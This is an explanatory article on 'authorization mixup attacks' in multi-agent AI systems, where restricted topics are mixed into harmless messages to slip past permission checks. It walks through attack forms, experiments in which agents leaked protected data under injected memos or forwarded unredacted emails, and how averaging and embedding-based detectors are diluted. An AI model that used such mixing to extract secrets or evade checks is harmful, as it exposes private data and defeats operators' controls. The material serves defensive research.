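# Authorization Mixup Attacks: Mixing Sensitive and Harmless Topics in Messages Between AI Agents

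## Agents, messages, sensitivity levels and permission checks

An authorization mixup attack is a way to get restricted information past a permission check by putting it in the same message as harmless information. It takes place in a multi-agent system, where several AI agents split up a task and coordinate by sending each other messages, mostly in ordinary language. Computer security has about fifty years of theory on who may read what, and much of it applies to such systems. But the theory assumes that information comes in containers, such as files, which someone has already marked as secret or harmless, and that assumption fits these systems poorly.

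### What the agents know and may know

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with a memory and tools it can call, such as a calendar, a database or an email account. It describes a multi-agent system as a set of collaborating agents, each responsible for particular applications. In some systems every agent sees every message, while in others, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, messages go from one agent to another.

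The agents hold different information partly because they do different jobs and partly for security. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its job needs, which limits the damage from a mistake or a hijacking. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and permissions. An agent may therefore hold facts that another agent running on the same model must not learn.

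For example, a company might have two agents. The personnel agent has access to the office hours, the holiday calendar and the planned layoffs. The scheduling agent, which books meetings, needs the hours and the holidays but should not have access to information about the layoffs.

Each of those three subjects is a topic, and each topic has a sensitivity level, a rank that limits which agents may receive it. An agent's clearance is the highest level it may receive. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a proposed defense for multi-agent systems, numbers the levels from 1 to a maximum *L* and lets information at level *i* go only to agents whose own level is *i* or higher. On that scale, the office hours and the holiday calendar are level 1 and the layoffs are level 3. The scheduling agent has clearance 1. The personnel agent must have clearance 3 because it holds the layoff plan.

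Representing sensitivity as a single number is a simplification. Military systems use four ranks (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret) and add categories for particular projects, so that clearance for one secret project gives no access to another. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a tutorial, describes a scheme with four ranks and eight categories that used 21 of the 1,024 possible labels. For the two agents here, three levels without categories are enough.

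### Roles, and the two Bell-LaPadula rules

Most companies assign permissions by job rather than by clearance level. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) formally describes this practice. An administrator assigns permissions to roles, such as teller, loan officer, doctor or pharmacist, and assigns roles to people. To do anything, a user must have an active role and be authorized to take on that role, and the role must include permission for the action. For example, a doctor can prescribe drugs but cannot pass that right to a nurse, and a pharmacist can dispense drugs but not prescribe them.

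Ferraiolo and Kuhn call the items on a role's list transactions. A transaction is a procedure together with the data it touches, so "read savings file" is a transaction but "read" alone is not. Because the designer ties the operation to the data in advance, the scheme does not need to look at the data each time. Agents cause trouble here. An administrator can put "send a message to the scheduling agent" on the personnel agent's list, but that operation is not tied to any particular data, so the message can be about anything the personnel agent knows.

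Secrecy ranks have their own, older rules. They come from a series of reports for the US Air Force that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began at the research organization MITRE. In Sandhu's notation, λ(s) is the level of a subject (a running program) and λ(o) is the level of an object (a file, say):

- A subject may read an object only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o). A program cannot read above its clearance.
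- A subject may write to an object only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o). A program cannot write to a lower level.

The reason for the first rule is obvious. The reason for the second is less so: it stops a program that has read a secret file from copying it into a public one. Nobody has to inspect what the program writes, because the rule treats all of its output as if it may contain anything the program could have read.

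If one counts a message as a write, the consequence for the example is drastic. The personnel agent, running at level 3, may not send the scheduling agent anything, including the office hours. The layoffs are safe and the scheduling agent is useless. (Messages in the other direction are fine, since they go up.)

The model has two ways around this. One is to work at a lower level, as when a person with a secret clearance logs in at the unclassified level to write an unclassified document. Programs running in that session cannot open secret files. The equivalent for agents would be a second copy of the personnel agent, at level 1, which has the hours and the calendar but has never received the layoff plan. The other way is to exempt "trustworthy" subjects from the second rule, which the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) allows if someone has demonstrated that they will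 not leak information.

Sandhu explains that the second rule does not apply to people, because the model trusts a person with a secret clearance to put only unclassified information in an unclassified document. It does not extend this trust to programs, which may contain hidden code that works against their users. A language-model agent is harder to place, because it writes prose and appears to use discretion, rather like a cleared employee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the language model as an untrusted component, whose good behavior may help but on which security must never depend. That seems the safer reading, since nobody has given the sort of demonstration that Bell asked for.

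### Who may open the file, and where the contents go

Access control decides who may open a resource. Information-flow control tracks the contents afterwards and limits where they may go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, makes the same distinction, with access control applied at the source of the data and information-flow control applied throughout the execution.

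Sandhu gives an example of why permission checks on individual files are not enough. Tom has a confidential file and lets Dick read it, but not Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which he owns, so he can let Harry read it. Harry can then learn Tom's secret even though every permission check was correct. Dick need not be disloyal, because Harry could give him a text editor with hidden code that makes the copy while Dick is typing.

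Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) observes that most access control mechanisms govern immediate access to objects and ignore the paths along which information can travel next. Those paths include copying, assignment and sending messages. The personnel agent is in Dick's position. It is entitled to open the layoff plan, so it passes the access check, but that check does not control what the agent then writes to a colleague. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about agents: access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

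To follow contents around, one needs a rule for what happens when they combine. Denning's rule is the join. The join of several levels is the lowest level that is at least as high as each of them, and where the levels form a simple ladder, that is just the maximum:

level(*a* combined with *b*) = max(level(*a*), level(*b*))

Suppose the company also has salary bands at level 2, which department heads may see. A note with only the office hours and the holiday calendar is level 1. Adding the salary bands makes it level 2, and adding even one line about the layoffs makes the whole note level 3, regardless of how much level 1 information it contains.

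Denning shows that the join is the only consistent choice. It lets a recipient have combined information exactly when the recipient may have every part separately. A looser rule would release a secret once someone combined it with something harmless, while a stricter rule would block some combinations even though the recipient could get every part separately. The scheduling agent may therefore receive the note about hours and holidays, but not the one that also mentions layoffs.

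*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents with built-in flow control, describes the same idea with lists of permitted readers instead of numbers. If A, B and C may read one source, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read anything derived from both. There is some dispute over whether every policy needs a join for every pair of labels. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) argues that policies often don't, and recommends returning to the looser orderings of Bell and LaPadula. The dispute doesn't matter for three numbered levels, because any two of them have a maximum.

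The join does presuppose that the parts already have levels. For files they usually do.

### Why free text is harder to protect

The classic model of permissions is a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. Tom's file has a column in this matrix, which the file's owner can fill in. Databases also control access to parts of a table, so the salary column of a payroll table can have stricter permissions than the column of names. In each case, a check can look up the entry without interpreting the data.

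An agent composes each sentence in a message as it writes, so the sentence has no owner and no entry in a permission list. In the formal model that Ji and colleagues use, a message between agents consists of the sender, the recipient and the text, with no record of how sensitive the text is.

It is also unclear what the entry would attach to. A single sentence in a reply can cover two topics, as in "From April the office opens at ten, since the second-floor team will be gone," where the opening time is at level 1 and the team's departure is at level 3. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general difficulty: a model processes its input as a stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the boundaries between tokens do not determine which stretches should share a label. The paper suggests falling back on existing units, such as whole messages or the website a passage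 came from. Those units are sensible for keeping sources apart, but they don't help when a single message mixes topics.

Rewording makes things worse, since "the second floor will be quiet after March" reveals much the same fact as the layoff plan but shares hardly a word with it. A fact can also leak without being mentioned. Denning called this implicit flow in ordinary programs. If a program sets *b* to zero only when *a* is zero, anyone who looks at *b* learns something about *a*, whether or not that instruction ran. A personnel agent can reveal the layoffs in a similar way if it keeps declining to confirm the second-floor team for meetings after March.

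A check on free text has to work out what the text means, and the right answer can depend on who is asking and how much detail they get. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, give the example of a senior manager and a junior analyst who ask an agent to summarize the same financial report. The manager should get the figures and client names, while the analyst should get an overview without them. They argue that fixed allow-or-deny rules suit static data but cannot express this distinction, so they propose a separate reasoning engine to make the judgment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a language model acting as the guard gives no guarantee of applying the policy consistently, and that an adversary can craft text to fool it. Both papers have a point, since replacing a fixed lookup with a model makes it possible to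 judge what text means but gives up the lookup's reliability.

### Where a check can sit

Suppose the scheduling agent asks for the office hours and the holiday calendar, and the personnel agent's answer also mentions the layoffs. The system could check permissions at five points along the way. Zhou and Zhang argue that each crossing from one party to another needs its own permission decision, because a valid permission at one crossing does not establish permission at the next.

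1. The pair of agents. The system compares sender and recipient before it considers any content. *AgentSafe* includes a check of this type, which permits communication if the sender's level is at least as high as the recipient's. Here 3 ≥ 1, so the message may go, and the result would be the same for any message between these two. (The direction is the reverse of the second Bell-LaPadula rule, which permits messages up and forbids them down.)

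2. The incoming request. The system asks whether the scheduling agent may make this request, and roles are a natural way to decide. A request for hours and holidays is perfectly proper, so it passes. That settles nothing about the answer: even when a request is valid, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, the system must still check that the response contains no secrets the requester may not see.

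3. The data read. This is the traditional home of access control, the moment when the personnel agent opens the layoff plan. Much depends on whose clearance counts. By the personnel agent's own clearance, 3, the read is fine. By the clearance of the agent it is answering, 1, the read fails and the plan stays closed. *Agents That Know Too Much* regards control over what an agent can reach as the primary protection, because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. It comes too late if the plan is already in the agent's memory from an earlier job.

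4. The outgoing reply. Only here do the actual words and the actual recipient exist together, so in principle a check has everything it needs. In practice it has a paragraph of free text with no labels on it.

5. The stored memory. The recipient may keep the message and draw on it later, perhaps when it answers a third agent. *AgentSafe* has a check here too. It files a message under its sensitivity level if the sender's level is high enough and the text passes a content test, and otherwise puts it in a separate "junk" store. By this point the scheduling agent may already have read about the layoffs, but the check can still affect who hears of them next.

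## What an authorization mixup attack is

Mao and colleagues introduced the term in an appendix to *AgentSafe*. They define it as an attack in which one agent sends another a message that mixes topics of different sensitivity, confusing the access control so that the attacker gets information it has no right to. In the running example, the scheduling agent could ask the personnel agent for the office hours, the holiday calendar and the planned layoffs in one message. The attack succeeds if the reply includes the layoffs.

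### The formula

The appendix also has a formula for what the attacker tries to maximize. In slightly simplified notation:

E [ **1**( T(*i*, *j*, *t*₁) ∧ … ∧ T(*i*, *j*, *t*ₖ) ∧ α(*i*, *j*) < max α(*t*ₙ) ) ]

- *i* and *j* are two agents, and *i* is the attacker.
- *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the topics of the message, so *k* is the number of topics.
- T(*i*, *j*, *t*ₙ) is true if the two agents interact on topic *t*ₙ. The sign ∧ means "and".
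- α(*i*, *j*) is the authorization level between the two agents, and α(*t*ₙ) is the sensitivity level of a topic. The maximum runs over all *k* topics.
- **1**(…) equals 1 if everything inside the parentheses is true, and 0 otherwise.
- E is the average over pairs of agents drawn at random, so the whole expression is the share of pairs for which the attack works.

The authorization level belongs to a pair of agents, not to either one alone. In one data set that Mao and colleagues built, it depends on how two people know each other. Coworkers of the fictional Nathaniel Carter may hear about possible layoffs in his department, while strangers may hear only about harmless matters such as his weekend hikes. For the two company agents, the natural value is the receiving agent's clearance, which is 1.

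Let *i* be the scheduling agent and *j* the personnel agent. The three topics are at levels 1, 1 and 3, so the maximum is 3. Since 1 < 3, the last condition holds, and the attack counts as a success if the agents take up all three topics. If the scheduling agent had left out the layoffs, the maximum would be 1 and the condition 1 < 1 would be false, so an ordinary request for hours and holidays does not count as an attack.

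### Two forms of the attack

The definition fits an attacker that asks for something, but the agent that sends the mixed message may also be the one that already has the secret. It helps to distinguish these two cases because they need different attackers.

In the request form, an agent with low clearance asks about permitted and restricted topics together, and the reply leaks restricted information. *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations between agents, contains a similar attack. An outside agent planning a trip for someone called Emma recommends places in Europe for rock climbing and diving. It then asks for her medical insurance number, supposedly to get the activities approved in advance. This makes the insurance number, which the agent has no legitimate reason to request, look like part of the travel planning.

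The experiments in *SwarmLeak* (2026) have a similar structure. Attackers pose as colleagues in a group chat. The victim agent's policy lets it discuss the non-sensitive details of its task but forbids it from posting any of five protected fields from its record. The victim's job is to help colleagues with the permitted part of the task, so it cannot protect itself by staying silent.

In the disclosure form, an agent that holds restricted content sends it alongside permitted content. The personnel agent might write a long and useful note on the spring calendar with a sentence about the layoffs in the middle. The agent may send such a note unprompted. A check on incoming requests then has nothing to examine, and only a check on the outgoing message can stop the leak before the recipient reads it.

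### What the attacker must know and control

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the defender is trying to protect. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: an outsider who controls content that agents read, an ordinary user, someone who controls a participating agent, and someone who controls infrastructure such as the message router. The first three matter here, because an attacker who controls the router may be able to read the messages directly and so hardly needs a mixup attack.

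In the request form of the attack, the attacker must control what one low-clearance agent asks. Taking over the agent would give the attacker that control, and being its user might be enough. The attacker must also know or guess that the restricted topic exists and which agent knows about it, and have some idea of what that agent normally discusses. The attacker does not need to know the secret, change the permissions, or tamper with the agent that knows it. The weakness of this form is that the victim, the agent being asked, writes the reply and so decides what to include and how to word it.

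The disclosure form requires more of the attacker, who must influence an agent that already holds the secret and be able to collect the message at the other end. But the attacker may also gain some control over the wording, which makes the leak harder to spot. An attacker that has taken over the sending agent completely already has the secret, and uses the mixed message only to get it out past the check.

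An outsider can sometimes do this without taking over any part of the system. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave language models a legitimate task, preparing a product offer, along with a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A memo influenced by the attacker listed these details as required for the offer. The attacker could not change the policy or the tool, and only needed to know roughly what the workflow was for and which fields the tool accepted. In 40 of the 90 sessions with an explicit policy restricting the details, the model still copied protected ones into the tool call. The call was otherwise valid, so it included the protected details alongside the material for a proper offer. The experiment used invented customers and sent nothing to a real service. The recipient was a tool rather than another agent, but the model likewise had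 permission to read the details and not to send them.

### The same leak without an attacker

A well-meaning agent can produce the same message. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks inside multi-agent systems, gives the example of a scheduler that passes on a patient's full medical history when only the appointment date matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that even agents told to keep something private routinely disclose it by being useful, for instance by justifying an action in a way that reveals a private commitment. The personnel agent might mention the second-floor team's departure only to explain the new opening time.

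*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such accidents happen. The researchers gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. Most tasks included sensitive information and stated who could see it, and the researchers counted how often it reached someone else. The rates depended heavily on the model and on how the agents were organized. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shared information too widely in at most 1.5% of tasks under any arrangement. Qwen3.7 Plus did so in 0.2% of tasks when working alone but in 25.3% when the work passed through three levels of supervisors. Even with Sol in charge of a three-level team of smaller GPT-5.4 Nano models, the rate was 32.2%.

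These figures include every kind of over-disclosure, whether or not the message mixed sensitive and harmless topics. They may also be somewhat high, because a language model counted the disclosures. On a hand-labeled sample, it missed none, but only 78% of those it flagged were real.

The formula doesn't include intent, so the definition also covers accidents. If the personnel agent volunteers information about the layoffs when answering an innocent question, the levels and topics are the same as in an attack. A defense that looks for suspicious behavior may therefore miss the accident, while one that checks the message's content may catch both.

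### A perfect check would stop it

The last condition in the formula, α(*i*, *j*) < max α(*t*ₙ), is also enough to define a defense. Given every topic's level, a check could compare the highest with the authorization level and block the message if the highest is greater, however many harmless topics the attacker added.

So the attack can work only if something prevents that comparison:

- The levels are unknown, as they usually are in fresh prose.
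- The levels are wrong. A classifier reads "the second floor will be quiet after March" and rates it as level 1 office news.
- The system never makes the comparison. It may check only whether these two agents are allowed to talk to each other.

Mao and colleagues' rule for matching information to clearances requires separate items with known sensitivity levels. In principle, it would defeat the attack if the system applied it to each topic separately, because the system would then release the hours and the calendar and withhold the layoffs.

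Taking the maximum can also miss a secret that two harmless parts reveal together. Suppose the current staff list and the April seating plan are both at level 1. Anyone who has both can work out who is leaving. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested a version of this problem. They split protected records into fragments that each passed inspection alone, then had a system decide whether to allow a prohibited action that used the reassembled record. The system allowed 413 of 480 prohibited actions when it checked the fragments one at a time, and none when it checked them all together. The researchers built the fragments for the test, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate how common it is. Strictly, this is a different attack from a mixup, where at least one topic is restricted from the start.

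And blocking the whole message is a poor sort of success. The scheduling agent still needs the hours and the holidays. Zhang and colleagues score a defense as

*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

where *D* is 1 if the prohibited use happens and *A* is 1 if the authorized use that the task requires succeeds. A check that blocks everything gets *D* = 0 but also *A* = 0, so its score is 0, the same as if it had let the secret out. By this standard, a check that takes the maximum and gives one verdict for the message fails on every mixed message.

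### Interaction is not disclosure

A more awkward problem with the formula is that T, which stands for an interaction on a topic, could include a refusal. Suppose the personnel agent sends the hours and the holidays and adds, "I can't discuss staffing changes." The two agents have arguably interacted on all three topics, so the refusal would count as a successful attack under the formula.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) distinguishes between a value crossing an authorization boundary and a value leaking. A value crosses the boundary when it is on its way to a recipient that isn't allowed to have it. It leaks only if that recipient can recover it from what arrives. If a filter replaces the value with a meaningless code on the way, the value has crossed the boundary but has not leaked.

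The formula can also count a successful attack as a failure. Because it joins the topics with "and", the agents must discuss all of them for the attack to count as a success. If the personnel agent describes the layoffs in detail but leaves out the holidays, the expression is 0, although the attacker got the sensitive information.

Both problems disappear if an attack counts as successful when *at least one* topic *t*ₙ has α(*t*ₙ) > α(*i*, *j*) and the recipient can recover restricted information about it. This is harder to measure, since someone has to decide what the recipient could recover, including from a pattern of refusals. But it is closer to the definition in words and to Mao and colleagues' experiments, where a language model or a person looked for traces of private information in an agent's output.

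### How much the mixing contributes

Set *k* = 1, and the formula reduces to

T(*i*, *j*, *t*₁) ∧ α(*i*, *j*) < α(*t*₁)

The formula for an authorization mixup also covers a scheduling agent that asks only for the layoff plan, which is a forbidden request with no mixing. A high success rate for the attack therefore does not show that mixing works, because the personnel agent might answer anything it is asked.

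To find out, one would put the same restricted question to the same agents, once alone and once among permitted topics. The effect of mixing is the difference:

effect of mixing = success rate with *k* > 1 − success rate with *k* = 1

If the agent revealed the layoffs in 40 of 100 direct requests and 45 of 100 mixed ones, mixing would add only five percentage points, and the company's main problem would be that its agent answers forbidden questions. Mixing could also lower the rate, if the contrast with harmless topics made the restricted one stand out. Mao and colleagues give no rate for *k* = 1, so their results don't show how much difference mixing makes. Leaving out such a baseline is typical of the field. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that might work just as well on a single agent, and only six of them included the single-agent comparison.

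*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a suggestive real case. An agent that managed its owner's mailbox refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. When asked to forward the full email, it did so, with the social security number, bank account and medical details unredacted. This is a single incident, and it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the second request differed from the first in two ways. It covered other material as well as the number, and it didn't mention the number, so the agent may have overlooked it.

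*Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison for a related problem. It studies prompt injection detectors, which are programs that flag hidden instructions in text. One instruction received an attack score of 0.523 on its own and 0.070 inside a harmless document. Because the document also made the text longer, the study then compared harmless prose with meaningless padding of the same length. The prose lowered the score and the padding raised it, so length did not explain the drop. A good test of authorization mixup would need the same control, with padding in place of the permitted topics.

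### Three attacks that are easy to confuse with it

Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions it should obey from text it should only read. As Dong and colleagues explain, the attacker's text may come directly, in a user's message, or indirectly, in a web page or document that the agent opens. A mixup attack does not need an injected instruction. The question "What are the hours, the holidays and the layoffs?" contains no hidden command, so a filter that looks for one would find nothing. The two attacks can also be combined. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the memo is an injection that produces a mixed message.

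Impersonation corrupts a different part of the comparison. In what Mao and colleagues call identity manipulation, the attacker poses as a trusted agent over many exchanges until the target confuses the two. If the scheduling agent passes itself off as the head of personnel, the system may correctly classify the layoffs as level 3 and still release them, because it has the wrong value for α(*i*, *j*). In a pure mixup attack, the system identifies every agent correctly but assigns the content the wrong level. Verifying the sender is therefore a good defense against impersonation but does nothing against mixing. Real attacks may use both, and the false colleagues in *SwarmLeak* come close to doing so.

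Mao and colleagues also describe an attack through an intermediary, in which an attacker that cannot get information from the agent holding it asks a third agent connected to both. For example, the scheduling agent might ask the facilities agent why the second floor needs no cleaning after March. This attack takes three agents and two links, whereas a mixup needs only two agents and one message. An attacker can also spread its questions over several messages, in which case the outcome depends on what the system remembers between them.

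## Why one verdict on a whole message misses the restricted part

Ideally, a check would find the most sensitive topic in a message and compare its level with the recipient's clearance. With free text, the check has to estimate that level, and the simplest methods reduce the whole message to one label or number. Most of them miss a topic that takes up only a small part of the message. Using the highest score of any part avoids this but raises more false alarms. Even with a perfect detector, a yes-or-no check can only deliver or block the whole message.

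### Checking the pair, or the main topic

The crudest check is based only on which agent is sending and which is receiving. To block discussion of the layoffs, it would have to forbid every message from the personnel agent to the scheduling agent.

A slightly better check finds the message's main topic and looks up that topic's level. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) uses a standard statistical model of text that treats a document as a mixture of topics whose shares add up to 1. Suppose the personnel agent's note is 50% office hours, 40% holidays and 10% layoffs. The main topic is office hours, which are level 1, so the note passes even though it includes the layoffs.

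Under this rule, the restricted topic affects the verdict only if it takes up more of the message than any other topic. An attacker therefore only needs to include more text about another topic, without disguising the restricted part. The same thing would happen by accident in an ordinary staff newsletter.

The classifier should report the most sensitive topic in a message instead of the main one. But to do so it has to detect one sentence among perhaps thirty, and the dilution studies below suggest that many detectors do this badly.

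### Averaging the scores

Suppose a detector gives each topic a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be restricted. A message has five topics. The layoffs score 0.95 and four harmless topics score 0.05 each. The average is

(0.95 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 1.15 / 5 = 0.23

A check that blocks anything scoring above 0.5 would block the layoffs on their own but let this message through. The detector identified the restricted topic with near certainty, but the averaging lost that information.

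With one restricted topic among *k* topics in total, the same scores give

average = 0.05 + 0.90 / *k*

The average is exactly 0.5 at *k* = 2 and 0.35 at *k* = 3, so two harmless topics are enough to get the layoffs through. Because the average never falls below 0.05, one option is to lower the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the layoffs in a message of up to 17 topics. But this works only if harmless topics reliably score 0.05. If some of them score 0.15, the check will also block messages in which nothing is restricted.

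The averaging can be hidden inside the detector, so that an operator sees only one number for the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. The simplest kind computes

score = (1/*n*) × Σ **w** · **x**ⱼ

where *n* is the number of tokens, **x**ⱼ is the activation vector of token *j* and **w** is a set of learned weights. A restricted sentence of 20 tokens in a message of 400 contributes only 5% of this sum. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs trained on short inputs coped poorly with long ones.

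### Comparing one embedding with a threshold

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for the meaning of a text. Embedding models give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular. A check can embed a description of the layoffs, embed the message, and block the message if the similarity is above some threshold. (AgentSafe's content test also relies on similarity.)

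To see what mixing does to this check, suppose that each of the *k* topics in a message has its own vector **t**₁ to **t**ₖ, that each vector has length 1, and that they are all perpendicular to each other. Suppose also that the message's vector **m** is their plain average:

**m** = (**t**₁ + … + **t**ₖ) / *k*

Let **t**ᵣ be the restricted topic. Its similarity to the message follows in three steps.

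1. The dot product of **m** and **t**ᵣ is 1/*k*, because the other topics are perpendicular to **t**ᵣ and contribute nothing.
2. The length of **m** is √(*k* × 1/*k*²) = 1/√*k*.
3. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the two lengths, so it is (1/*k*) / (1/√*k*) = 1/√*k*.

A message only about the layoffs has similarity 1. With four topics the similarity is 0.5, and with nine it is 0.33. A check with threshold θ catches the restricted topic only while the number of topics, *k*, is below 1/θ², so a threshold of 0.6 misses it once the message has three topics, and a threshold of 0.3 misses it once there are twelve.

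Most messages don't give every topic equal space. With unequal shares *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the same steps give

similarity = *s*ᵣ / √(*s*₁² + … + *s*ₖ²)

For the note that is 50% hours, 40% holidays and 10% layoffs, this comes to 0.1 / √0.42, or about 0.15. With three equal topics, it would be 0.58. The layoffs are hidden here because they make up a small share of the note, and an attacker can shrink that share without adding topics.

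Real embeddings only approximate this result, which assumes that a message's vector is an average of topic vectors. That assumption has some support. Freyaldenhoven proves that if documents are mixtures of topics, averaging a document's word vectors gives a linear function of its topic shares. But many embedding models don't average. *M3DR* (2025) compared averaging with using only the last token's vector, on a document-retrieval benchmark. The last token scored 49.3 and the average 35.9 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the paper suggests that averaging dilutes important information. For a last-token model, 1/√*k* is at best a rough guide.

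Perpendicular topics are a less realistic assumption, because office hours, holidays and layoffs all involve staff and dates, so their vectors will overlap. Suppose every pair of topics has a similarity of 0.3. A message with the layoffs and three harmless topics then has a similarity of 0.69 to the layoffs, up from 0.5 when the topics were perpendicular, but the similarity for a message with four harmless topics and no layoffs also rises, from 0 to 0.44. With nine topics in each message, the two figures are 0.61 and 0.49, so the gap in which a threshold can separate them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.13.

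The vector may still contain information about the layoffs. In Freyaldenhoven's model, different mixtures of topics always have different vectors, so one could in principle recover each topic's share from the vector. The comparison with a single threshold discards that information. Real vectors also have limits. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) relates the number of dimensions in an embedding to the sets of documents that a search can return with it. Some search systems avoid the problem by keeping several vectors for each text, so that a text can match a query through one of its parts even if the rest is about something else. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes this approach.

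### Taking the maximum, and what it costs

If the check uses the highest score of any part, the five-topic message scores 0.95, and adding harmless topics can't lower that score. Kramár and colleagues adopted this idea for long inputs. Their MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token instead of the average, which they say prevents dilution when harmful content is a small part of the text.

Checking each part separately causes more false alarms, because every extra part is another chance for the detector to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of harmless parts, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags none of ten harmless parts is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so it blocks about 18% of harmless ten-part messages.

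| Topics in the message | Average score, one restricted | Highest score, one restricted | Similarity (1/√*k*), one restricted | Chance of a false alarm under the maximum, none restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 33% |

Parts of the same message usually resemble each other, so the detector's mistakes tend to occur together, and the false alarm rate per message will often be lower than if the mistakes were independent. If the detector always got either all ten parts right or all ten wrong, the rate would stay at 2%. To guarantee 2% per message with ten independent parts, the detector would need a rate of about 0.2% per part, which requires a stricter threshold that misses more of the restricted topics.

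The false-alarm rate can also be much higher than 2% per part for some models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 classify online comments one at a time. It caught 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic, which works out to false alarms on about 30% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a check that takes the maximum would block 83% of harmless messages with five independent parts.

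In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) measured the effect by testing eleven guards, small classifiers that look for injected instructions, on real legal contracts. They split each contract into chunks, mostly of 512 tokens, and counted it as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5. The median contract had 13 chunks. One guard, ProtectAI v2, flagged 61% of 683 unaltered commercial contracts, and another, based on DistilBERT, flagged 92%. If the chunks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 7% per chunk would be enough to explain the ProtectAI v2 result. The number of chunks matters less for the DistilBERT guard, which gives nearly any contract text a score close to 1.

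As a compromise between the average and the maximum, Kramár and colleagues also tried averaging the scores within every window of ten tokens and taking the highest of those averages. A single stray token then counts for less, but a restricted sentence can still fill a window and produce a high score.

### A yes-or-no check must leak or block

Even with a perfect detector, a single verdict on the whole message must either leak the layoffs or withhold the hours and the holidays. Changing the threshold only changes which error occurs.

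A little arithmetic shows how the choice plays out when the detector is uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that a message includes something restricted, *L* the cost of a leak, and *B* the cost of withholding the permitted parts. Delivering the message has an expected cost of *pL* and blocking it costs *B*, so the check should block when

*p* > *B* / *L*

If a leak is 50 times as bad as a withheld reply, the check should block any message with more than a 2% chance of containing restricted material. At *p* = 0.03, 97 in 100 of the messages it blocks will be harmless. If a leak is twice as bad, the check should deliver a message with a 49% chance of containing restricted material. A better detector would push *p* closer to 0 or 1, which helps with purely harmless and purely restricted messages. But a mixed message does contain restricted material, so its *p* should be 1, and the harm is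 then *B* or *L*, whichever is smaller.

If the system returns a blocked note to the personnel agent for rewriting, the agent has to guess what to cut, because the verdict doesn't show which part was the problem. The agent may guess wrong, since it might not have included the layoffs if its judgment about them were reliable.

Blocking a message can also reveal the secret, as a pattern of refusals does. A check that can release part of a message still lets through harmless details such as the hours and the holidays, but the missing part may reveal just as much.

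### How much harmless text weakens detection

Several research groups have measured dilution directly, but none tested permission levels. They tested detectors for insults, hate speech, harmful requests or injected instructions. Such content is often recognizable from the text alone, whereas "the second-floor team leaves in April" is restricted only because of who is reading it. A developer can train a general insult detector on thousands of examples, but a detector for layoff news needs information about the particular company's layoffs. The detection rates below therefore can't be carried over to an authorization mixup. A sentence about layoffs also resembles ordinary office news more than an insult resembles a polite comment, which might make it easier to hide, but these studies didn't test that.

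Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave three small open models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences from online comments and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, added harmless ones, and tested 128 random lists for each setting. As the lists grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless.

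The second of those declines, in the share of flags that are correct, would happen even without dilution. Suppose a model finds 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever the length of the list. With 10 harmful sentences among 20, about 95% of its flags are correct. With 10 among 200, only 49% are correct, because there are more harmless sentences to flag by mistake. The fall in the share of harmful sentences found can't be explained this way, so it is the evidence of dilution.

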